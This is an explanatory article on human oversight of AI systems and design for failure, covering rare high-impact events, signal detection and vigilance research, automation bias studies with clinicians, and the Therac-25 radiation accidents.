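# Human oversight and design for failure in AI systems: safeguards against rare, high-impact events

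## Human oversight and design for failure: the basic ideas

Human oversight of AI means that people supervise an AI system and can step in when something goes wrong. Design for failure means building a system on the assumption that parts of it will go wrong, so that the damage stays small when they do. Organisations that use AI in hospitals, vehicles, banks and public offices usually rely on both. For example, a radiologist checks a diagnostic program's reports, and the hospital arranges its work so that one wrong report does not by itself harm a patient. Both kinds of safeguard are older than modern AI, and much of their vocabulary comes from aviation, nuclear power and the process industries.

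### Faults, failures and rare events

Engineers who study the dependability of computers use "fault", "error" and "failure" for successive links in a chain of causes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years before it becomes active and produces an error, and many errors never affect anything outside the system.

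A program that examines head CT scans for bleeding might be trained only on images from one make of scanner. The gap in the training data is a fault, which stays dormant as long as the hospital uses that make. If the hospital then buys a different scanner, the program might compute a 3% probability of bleeding for a patient who is bleeding. That value is an error. The program fails if it then reports the scan as clear, but not if an internal check rejects the value first. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a program meets its specification but the specification was inadequate. This matters for AI because developers often use machine learning for tasks they cannot fully specify.

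A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm if circumstances turn out badly. In the hospital it might be a patient with an unnoticed bleed at the back of the queue. A failure of the program can create that hazard, but so can a correct warning on a screen that nobody watches. Conversely, the failure does no harm if a clinician reads the scan within minutes anyway. (Research on oversight uses "error" more loosely than dependability engineers do, for any wrong output of an AI system.)

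A rare high-impact event combines a low probability with severe harm. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, uses the term "tail event" and treats attention to such events as a requirement of any competent risk management. A small calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose that 1 decision in 100 by an AI system contains a minor mistake that costs €100, and that 1 in 100,000 leads to a disaster that costs €1 million. Expected loss is probability multiplied by cost, so for each decision:

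- minor mistakes: 1/100 × €100 = €1
- disasters: 1/100,000 × €1,000,000 = €10

The disasters are a thousand times rarer than the minor mistakes, yet they account for €10 of every €11 of expected loss, or about 91%. An organisation that makes 10,000 such decisions a year will make roughly 100 minor mistakes. Its chance of having no disaster that year is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%, and its chance of having none in five years is still about 61%. Most such organisations would therefore have five-year records that include only minor mistakes, which are the smaller part of their risk. A reviewer who catches half of the minor mistakes and none of the disasters lowers the expected loss by less than 5%, half as much as a safeguard that prevents one disaster in ten.

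The calculation treats one loss of €1 million as equivalent to 10,000 losses of €100, which understates the harm to anyone the larger loss would ruin. It also assumes that the figure of 1 in 100,000 is known, but in practice this is often the hardest number to obtain.

### Who has the last word

People can have several roles in decisions that involve AI. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg draws this distinction in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, and lists separately the use of AI merely to support human decisions. In that use, the AI has an advisory role and gives a recommendation that the person may reject.

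Usually the AI advises and the person decides, but the roles can be reversed. For example, an automated vehicle might stop at an obstruction, ask a remote person whether the lane beyond is open, and then decide itself whether to proceed.

One way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | Who has the last word | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
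| Human in the loop | The person, in every case | The decision does not take effect |
| Human on the loop | The system, unless the person intervenes | The system carries on |
| AI advises, human decides | The person | Nobody decides |
| Human advises, AI decides | The system | The system waits or decides without advice |

An inattentive person on the loop thus lets a failure continue, whereas an inattentive person in the loop at least delays the system's action, unless they have begun to approve everything by reflex. The table describes only formal authority, and a manager who accepts every recommendation unread has in effect handed the decision to the machine, even if the procedure assigns it to the manager.

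### The aims and layers of oversight

A person's position does not determine whether their presence reduces risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice something odd does not count; an organisation has to assign the task and train people for it.

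Gaube and colleagues name three aims of human oversight, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The second is error detection, which is harder because the person must recognise inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The third is synergy, in which the human and the AI together perform better than either does alone. Synergy requires people to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones in place, since a needless override can itself cause harm.

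Synergy can be a misleading standard for rare events because joint performance is normally an average over many cases, and ordinary cases dominate that average. In the example with the €1 million disaster, a human–AI team could halve the minor mistakes and clearly beat both the human and the AI working alone, yet leave more than 95% of the expected loss unchanged.

The framework also divides oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient before it does harm. In systemic oversight, a system designer monitors the tool over many scans for model drift (a change in the model's performance over time) and retrains the model if necessary. In compliance oversight, a compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining so that the hospital meets its regulatory or contractual obligations. One person may hold several of these roles,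 and the roles depend on one another. The radiologist can override a report but cannot repair the tool, so she needs a way to report problems to those who can. This is especially valuable for rare failures, because an individual may see a particular failure once in a career and take it for a fluke, while someone who pools reports from many hospitals may see it recur.

Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The exercise is evidence that the template helps people find gaps in a written oversight plan, but it did not measure whether oversight designed this way prevents more harm.

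### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The framework draws on earlier work by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if he or she meets four conditions.

The overseer needs "epistemic access", which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. The overseer also needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power is needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or the chance to object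 in a workplace where objections are ignored by default. A person who advises a machine also has only a pseudo-option if the machine can disregard the advice.

Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. An overseer can lose it through exhaustion or because of the job itself. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, even a conscientious overseer lacks self-control in this sense. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. A malicious overseer lacks them, and a conflict of roles can also undermine them. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must guard against unfair rankings and at the same time invite only the best-looking candidates. Accountability requirements can also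 discourage intervention, because an overseer who must file a report after every override, and doubts that they can justify one, may let a bad output stand.

On this account, causal power, knowledge and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Someone appointed to answer for a system without the means to change its behaviour lacks causal power, and so is not morally responsible in this sense. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of control and note that overseers can become scapegoats. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports consistent results from an experiment with a simulated oversight task. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one.

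Oversight can be more or less effective, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how effective it must be in a given setting. Their conditions are therefore more useful for explaining why an overseer is failing than for certifying that one is good enough. Designers can also influence some conditions more than others. Better displays improve an overseer's knowledge, and a working stop button gives them the power to intervene, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions. The paper suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

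### Expecting failure

Even an overseer who meets all four conditions cannot deal with every risk, so Gaube and colleagues place oversight inside a larger system of risk management. The rest of that system is based on a principle that several industries adopted, which is to design on the assumption that things will fail.

In a 1988 advisory circular, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked aircraft designers to assume that any single element, component or connection may fail during any flight, however improbable the failure. Such a failure should not prevent the aircraft from continuing safely and landing. The circular's replacement, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), keeps a section on fail-safe design and refers to a "no-single-failure requirement". The rule is useful where probabilities are uncertain because a designer cannot avoid it by arguing that a part almost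 never breaks.

Nuclear engineers call their version defence in depth. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out five levels: conservative design, control systems, safety systems, management of severe accidents, and emergency response outside the plant. When one level fails, the next comes into play. A later IAEA report, *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), still uses five levels. Prevention has priority because a plant generally performs worse once it has left normal conditions, which makes later measures less effective and less predictable. The 1996 report also warns that having several defences does not justify running the plant when one of them is missing. The same reasoning applies to AI, where having a human reviewer does not justify a weak technical barrier.

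Engineers of large computer services reached a similar view because their systems have so many parts. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told *Communications of the ACM*, "Everything fails, all the time". Bits flip in storage, and even in transit over a network protocol that is supposed to prevent it. Amazon's engineers therefore attach a checksum to data, a short number computed from the contents and used to detect changes. A background process also continually searches stored objects for decay. Virginia Tech's *Anticipate failure and engineer systems to handle it gracefully* makes it a working rule that owners of the university's cloud services should expect individual machines to fail and plan for it.

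The practices of these industries fit under five tasks, which the CT program can illustrate.

1. Prevent: the hospital uses the program only for scanners and patient groups on which it has tested the program.
2. Detect: software flags possible misdiagnoses, and a senior radiologist audits a sample of reports.
3. Contain: a clinician reads every scan within a fixed time, so that a missed bleed costs minutes instead of days. Nuclear plants contain fires in the same spirit, with separate fire zones and physical distance between duplicate safety systems.
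4. Recover: staff correct the report, recall the patient and continue without the program if they have to.
5. Learn: the hospital informs the supplier and changes the program or the procedure. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry gave more weight to human factors and to the analysis of operating experience.

The analogy with data storage is weakest for detection. A checksum can test mechanically whether a file is intact, but no comparable test can establish whether a diagnosis is right. This is a large part of why organisations rely on people to detect errors.

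### What automation leaves to people

Doubts about whether people are suited to that role predate the current generation of AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) begins with designers who see human operators as unreliable and want to eliminate them. She finds two ironies in this attitude. Designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. And designers who try to remove operators still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator's job becomes an arbitrary collection of tasks that tend to be the hard ones, often with little support.

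These remaining tasks are to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concludes that automatic alarms should watch for unlikely abnormalities, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

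Her next point concerns judgement more than attention. Where the rules for a decision are fully specified, a computer applies them faster and to more variables than a person can follow, so nobody can check in real time that it is applying them correctly. A person can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the monitor has no sound basis for judging the results either. Monitoring machine-learning systems is arguably harder still, since there may be no explicit rule to compare with the output.

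Bainbridge supports her argument with studies but does not estimate how often oversight fails. She writes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Her recommendations depend on how fast a failure unfolds. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is usable. If a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. Where such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

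She also disagrees with graceful degradation, a common form of design for failure in which a system continues with reduced function after a fault, because it can hide the fault from the operator. An automatic controller may compensate for a growing problem until the problem exceeds its capacity, and the operator then has to take over a system that is already out of control. Bainbridge wants automatic systems to "fail obviously". Operators also get less practice at taking over as the automation improves, and she suggests that the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training.

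## Why people miss rare errors

Bainbridge's doubts concern an operator who watches a process and takes over when it fails. Someone who reviews an AI system's outputs faces similar difficulties, which can arise at several points between when an error appears and when it is corrected.

### Review as a chain

A reviewer stops an error only if four things happen in order. The reviewer must notice that something may be wrong, judge correctly that it is wrong, decide to act on that judgement, and act before the harm occurs. The probability of success is a product of conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

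P(success) = P(notice) × P(judge correctly, given notice) × P(decide to act, given both) × P(act in time, given all three)

Suppose the radiologist who checks the CT program notices something odd in 80% of its wrong reports and correctly judges 90% of those to be wrong. She decides to override 90% of the reports she has judged wrong, and does so in time in 95% of those cases. She therefore stops 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 62%, of the wrong reports. The other 38% get past her, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time. If training made the last three steps perfect, 20% would still get past her because she noticed nothing odd in them.

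Conspicuous errors are easier to notice and to judge, so a test of reviewers' judgement on conspicuous errors will overestimate how well they judge less obvious ones. A trial that directs reviewers to a suspicious report measures their judgement, but not whether they would have noticed the report on their own.

The later steps depend largely on the reviewer's position, for instance on whether she must justify each override afterwards. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), says that operators may also defer to a system because they feel unqualified to challenge it on specialised data. Even a willing operator needs enough time to react and an interface that lets her intervene quickly. The rarity of errors mainly affects the first two steps, an effect psychologists have studied since the Second World War.

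### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons people miss an error. The observer may be unable to tell it apart from ordinary cases, or may suspect it but want more evidence before reporting it.

For a reviewer of AI outputs, the signal is a wrong output. A hit is a wrong output that the reviewer flags, a miss is one that the reviewer lets through, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer flags. Signal detection theory assumes that every output arouses some suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the distributions for wrong and correct outputs overlap. The reviewer flags any output that arouses more suspicion than a threshold, called the criterion and written c. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations.

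Let H be the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, and let z convert a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, then:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag. A reviewer who flags 80% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.90, and a c of about 0.61. If this reviewer becomes more reluctant and the false-alarm rate drops to 0.1% while d′ stays the same, the hit rate falls to about 42%. The reviewer then catches little more than half as many errors as before, even though their ability to recognise errors hasn't changed. This is why *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 paper on sustained attention, objects to studies that report only detection rates.

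### When review pays

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000,000 cases and errs in 1,000 of them. The reviewer with the 80% hit rate prevents 800 of those errors, but also overrides 2% of the 999,000 correct outputs, which adds 19,980 errors. Review therefore raises the number of wrong results from 1,000 to 20,180.

The review can still be worthwhile if a missed error is much more costly than a wrong override. Leaving the reviewer's wages aside, the benefit exceeds the harm when 800 times the cost of a missed error is greater than 19,980 times the cost of a wrong override. A missed error must therefore cost more than about 25 times as much. In general, with p for the proportion of outputs that are wrong, review pays when

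cost of a missed error ÷ cost of a wrong override > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (F ÷ H)

Here the right-hand side is 999 × 0.025, or about 25. A hospital would probably accept that ratio for missed bleeds, where a wrong override might mean an unnecessary second scan, but a company that sorts customer enquiries probably would not. The required ratio also rises as an AI system makes fewer errors. If the error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 and the reviewer performs as before, the ratio rises from 25 to about 2,500.

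The reviewer's threshold matters as much as the error rate. The table compares the original reviewer with the more reluctant one, who has the same sensitivity.

| Per 1,000,000 cases | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 800 | 423 |
| Errors missed | 200 | 577 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 19,980 | 999 |
| Cost ratio above which review pays | about 25 | about 2.4 |

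The stricter threshold prevents 18,981 wrong overrides but misses 377 more errors. It is the better choice only if a missed error does less than about 50 times as much harm as a wrong override. An organisation can also reduce the harm from false alarms, for instance by having a second reader check flagged outputs before anyone changes them.

### Alarms for very rare events

The same arithmetic applies to automatic alarms, with more extreme results. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and an alarm detects 99% of such events and sounds falsely in 1% of other cases. In 10,000,000 cases there will be about 100 events. The alarm will sound for 99 of them and for 99,999 of the 9,999,900 cases without an event, so only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is genuine.

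If one alarm in 1,000 is genuine, an employee who handles 20 alarms a day can expect a genuine one about every ten working weeks. A colleague who dismisses every alarm unread will be right 99.9% of the time but will miss every genuine event. Staff in this position learn to dismiss alarms because on nearly every day all of them are false.

The alarm raises the probability of the event about a hundredfold. But for half the alarms to be genuine, the designer would have to reduce the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.001%. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would make almost no difference. Network security analysts already work under similar conditions. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how they must investigate large numbers of alerts one by one, most of them false positives.

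### Long watches

In 1943 the Royal Air Force's airborne radar operators were failing to notice German submarines on their screens, although they were well trained and had every reason to concentrate. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced their working conditions in the laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his Clock Test, in which a line like a clock hand moved in steps across a plain white background. Participants watched it for two hours and had to report the occasional double jump.

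In an early experiment, the accuracy of people watching for rare signals fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15. People also detected signals less well when signals were rarer, and when background events came faster, even if the proportion of signals stayed the same.

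Researchers have disputed since 1963 whether observers lose sensitivity or raise their threshold. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the vigilance decrement to a stricter threshold, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity (d′). Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the dispute in *The vigilance decrement* and point to a third possibility, that observers stop attending for a while. Someone who looks away or daydreams produces neither hits nor false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter threshold combined with lower sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study that found all three changes, and later studies with the same method that confirmed only the stricter threshold and the lapses of attention.

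These experiments resemble the work of a human on the loop. A human in the loop has to respond to every case, which is closer to what people do in visual search experiments.

### Rare targets

In those experiments, participants look for a target among other items and report whether it is present. Wolfe and colleagues published the best-known result in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

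Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers' thresholds were stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Observers could still recognise a target but wanted more evidence before reporting one. They may also give up sooner, because a second threshold sets how long they search before answering "absent".

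A stricter threshold is partly a sensible response to the base rate. A reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible should flag less when errors become rarer, because a larger share of the flags will be wrong. But a stricter threshold does damage where missing an error is far worse than raising a false alarm, as in cancer screening or the review of high-stakes AI decisions.

The shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger when experimenters told participants after each display whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that constant confirmation of "absent" answers strengthens the expectation that targets are scarce. In some classification experiments without feedback, people do the opposite and widen a category as examples of it become rare. A reviewer of AI outputs who seldom learns whether their judgments were right might therefore start to flag trivial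 oddities. Many searchers outside the lab get little immediate feedback, so experiments that provide it may overstate the low-prevalence effect in practice.

There are other reasons for caution about the size of the effect. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a pattern consistent with publication bias, and more than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of displays, so they do not directly measure what happens when errors occur once in 100,000 cases, although larger reductions in prevalence went with larger shifts. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners were also susceptible.

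Inattention may explain more of the misses than the threshold account implies. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked the attention of 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed the misses mainly to mind wandering. If they are right, telling reviewers to be more suspicious would not address the main cause of the misses.

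### Reliance on the machine

An AI system gives its user an answer, usually a correct one, which participants in the Clock Test and ordinary search experiments don't get. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on two consequences in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and automation bias means accepting its output instead of checking it oneself. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a caseworker with a full inbox will tend to give less attention to the part of the job that the machine normally gets right.

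The EDPS mentions the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a caseworker signs but the machine in effect makes. When operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself. Trials have since measured how much incorrect AI advice misleads professionals.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It massively overdosed patients in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. These records show in detail how operators became used to error messages.

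The machine could stop in two ways when it detected a fault. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. A "treatment pause" allowed the operator to resume up to five times by pressing a single key, P for "proceed". Some messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She had understood from her instruction that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

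In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to proceed, as was standard practice, and did so after each pause until the machine suspended treatment after the fifth. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

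Canada's radiation protection authority then asked AECL to remove the option to proceed after a dose-rate malfunction. AECL reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

The next March, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays where she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected it so quickly that the edit triggered a software fault. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a delivered dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she could not tell that the patient had felt a shock and was getting up to find help. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The patient died of complications five months later.

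Habituation explains why the operator pressed P, but not the first overdose, which was over before anyone could have reacted. She noticed the message but misjudged it because the display indicated too little radiation when the patient had received far too much. Leveson and Turner say the basic mistakes were poor software engineering and building a machine that relied on software for its safety. The older Therac-20 contained the same software fault, but its independent protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on, so the fault only blew fuses.

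Three weeks after the first Tyler accident, the same operator saw Malfunction 54 again. This time the intercom worked, and she heard a loud noise and her patient moaning. She ran into the room and then alerted the hospital physicist, who took the machine out of service. The patient died within three weeks. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and she and the physicist reproduced the fault, which AECL's engineers had failed to do after the first accident.

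Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, drew on the Therac-25 in a 2026 opinion piece for Military Times. He argued that putting a human in the loop only to approve a machine's actions is a design failure. The case supports him on the P key, but the second Tyler accident also shows that the same operator could respond quickly once she had evidence from outside the faulty display.

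### Remedies

Klein and Feltmate report that in Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the vigilance decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second pauses every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people also detect signals better when they are displayed for longer, up to about four seconds, and when they are both seen and heard. These results come from simple signals such as flashes and tones, so they support short shifts and conspicuous warnings for AI reviewers only by analogy.

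The low-prevalence effect has been harder to reduce. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved detection. For that change, the experimenters inserted short bursts with frequent targets and feedback between longer periods with rare targets and no feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect from a lower threshold. In the table above, moving from the stricter threshold to the original one similarly catches 377 more errors but overrides 18,981 more correct outputs. The evidence on slower responses is mixed, since Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay did reduce the shift.

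Schwark and colleagues falsely told participants that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses, which made them more willing to report a target and improved detection. In a simulated mammography task, Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in the feedback after each block of images, and participants became so willing to report cancer that the usual effect reversed. An employer could hardly lie to reviewers for long without losing their trust. A more honest way to show reviewers more errors is to insert known ones on purpose, called seeded errors.

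Appeals to motivation may work better in search than they did in Mackworth's long watches. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants' own interest in the task helped. Payment can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a 2023 study, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when all targets earned the same. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

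## What happens when people review AI advice

Doctors, recruiters and loan officers often use AI systems that recommend an answer and leave the decision to them. Experiments have measured how often such people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

### A heart-sound program that gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system appeared to recommend an answer for each sound, but the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand to control how many were wrong. Participants read beforehand that the system was 96% accurate in validation. The recommendations were right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten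 after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and each sound had only two possible answers, so participants agreed with a wrong recommendation about 42% of the time. They would have made some of these mistakes without the advice. But half of the participants also classified each sound before they saw the recommendation, and their accuracy before seeing it did not change significantly over the four blocks. In the last three blocks, it was higher than accuracy with the advice.

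Reviewers did not do better here when they judged each case before seeing the recommendation. Judging first is a common proposal for keeping reviewers alert, since people who already have an opinion are expected to use the recommendation to check it rather than as a starting point. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation straight away. Those who judged first changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it doesn't support the claim that judging first protects against bad advice.

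Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed. Part of the reason may be statistical. A reviewer who never learns the right answers can judge a system only by how often it disagrees with her. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

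- system 90% accurate: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of cases
- system 60% accurate: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of cases

Over ten sounds, that is a difference between two or three disagreements and four or five, which could easily be due to chance. But chance cannot explain the last block, in which the same reviewer would disagree with the system on eight sounds in ten.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest another reason. As the system deteriorated, the participants who judged first became less confident in their own initial answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the system, possibly because they had read that the system was 96% accurate.

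The experiment was a laboratory task without a patient, a medical history or a colleague to ask. Over a third of the participants were students and fewer than a quarter were experienced physicians, although experience did not affect the results. Reliability always fell in the same order and within a single session, whereas a real malfunction might be subtler or come and go. The last block combined two changes, so the separate effect of the mismatched pictures is unknown. Half of the sounds were abnormal, so participants did not have to look for something rare.

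### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

An earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), showed that radiologists are also susceptible to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on diagnostic AI, describes the procedure and results. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for rating the findings in a breast image. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

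| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. However, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these results with readings made without AI. The differences in the table therefore combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Sánchez adds that a system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far less accurate than those in clinical use.

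Dratsch has suggested several remedies, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), including showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their own decisions. Having to justify overrides can discourage radiologists from overriding the AI, so they would have to be equally accountable for the suggestions they accept.

A system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening. But the result suggests that readers take the absence of a prompt as evidence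 that there is no cancer, which is a particular problem with rare failures that a system was never trained to recognise.

Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to accept advice when uncertain. Training has not been shown to remove this bias. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Some received suggestions that had been altered to include serious errors in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not test whether the course reduced the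 effect.

### People and AI compared with either alone

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful human oversight: the person and the AI together perform better than the AI alone, or they perform at least as well as the person alone. The same arrangement can meet one standard and fail the other.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A negative value means the human-AI combination did worse than whatever it was compared with.

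| Human–AI combination compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

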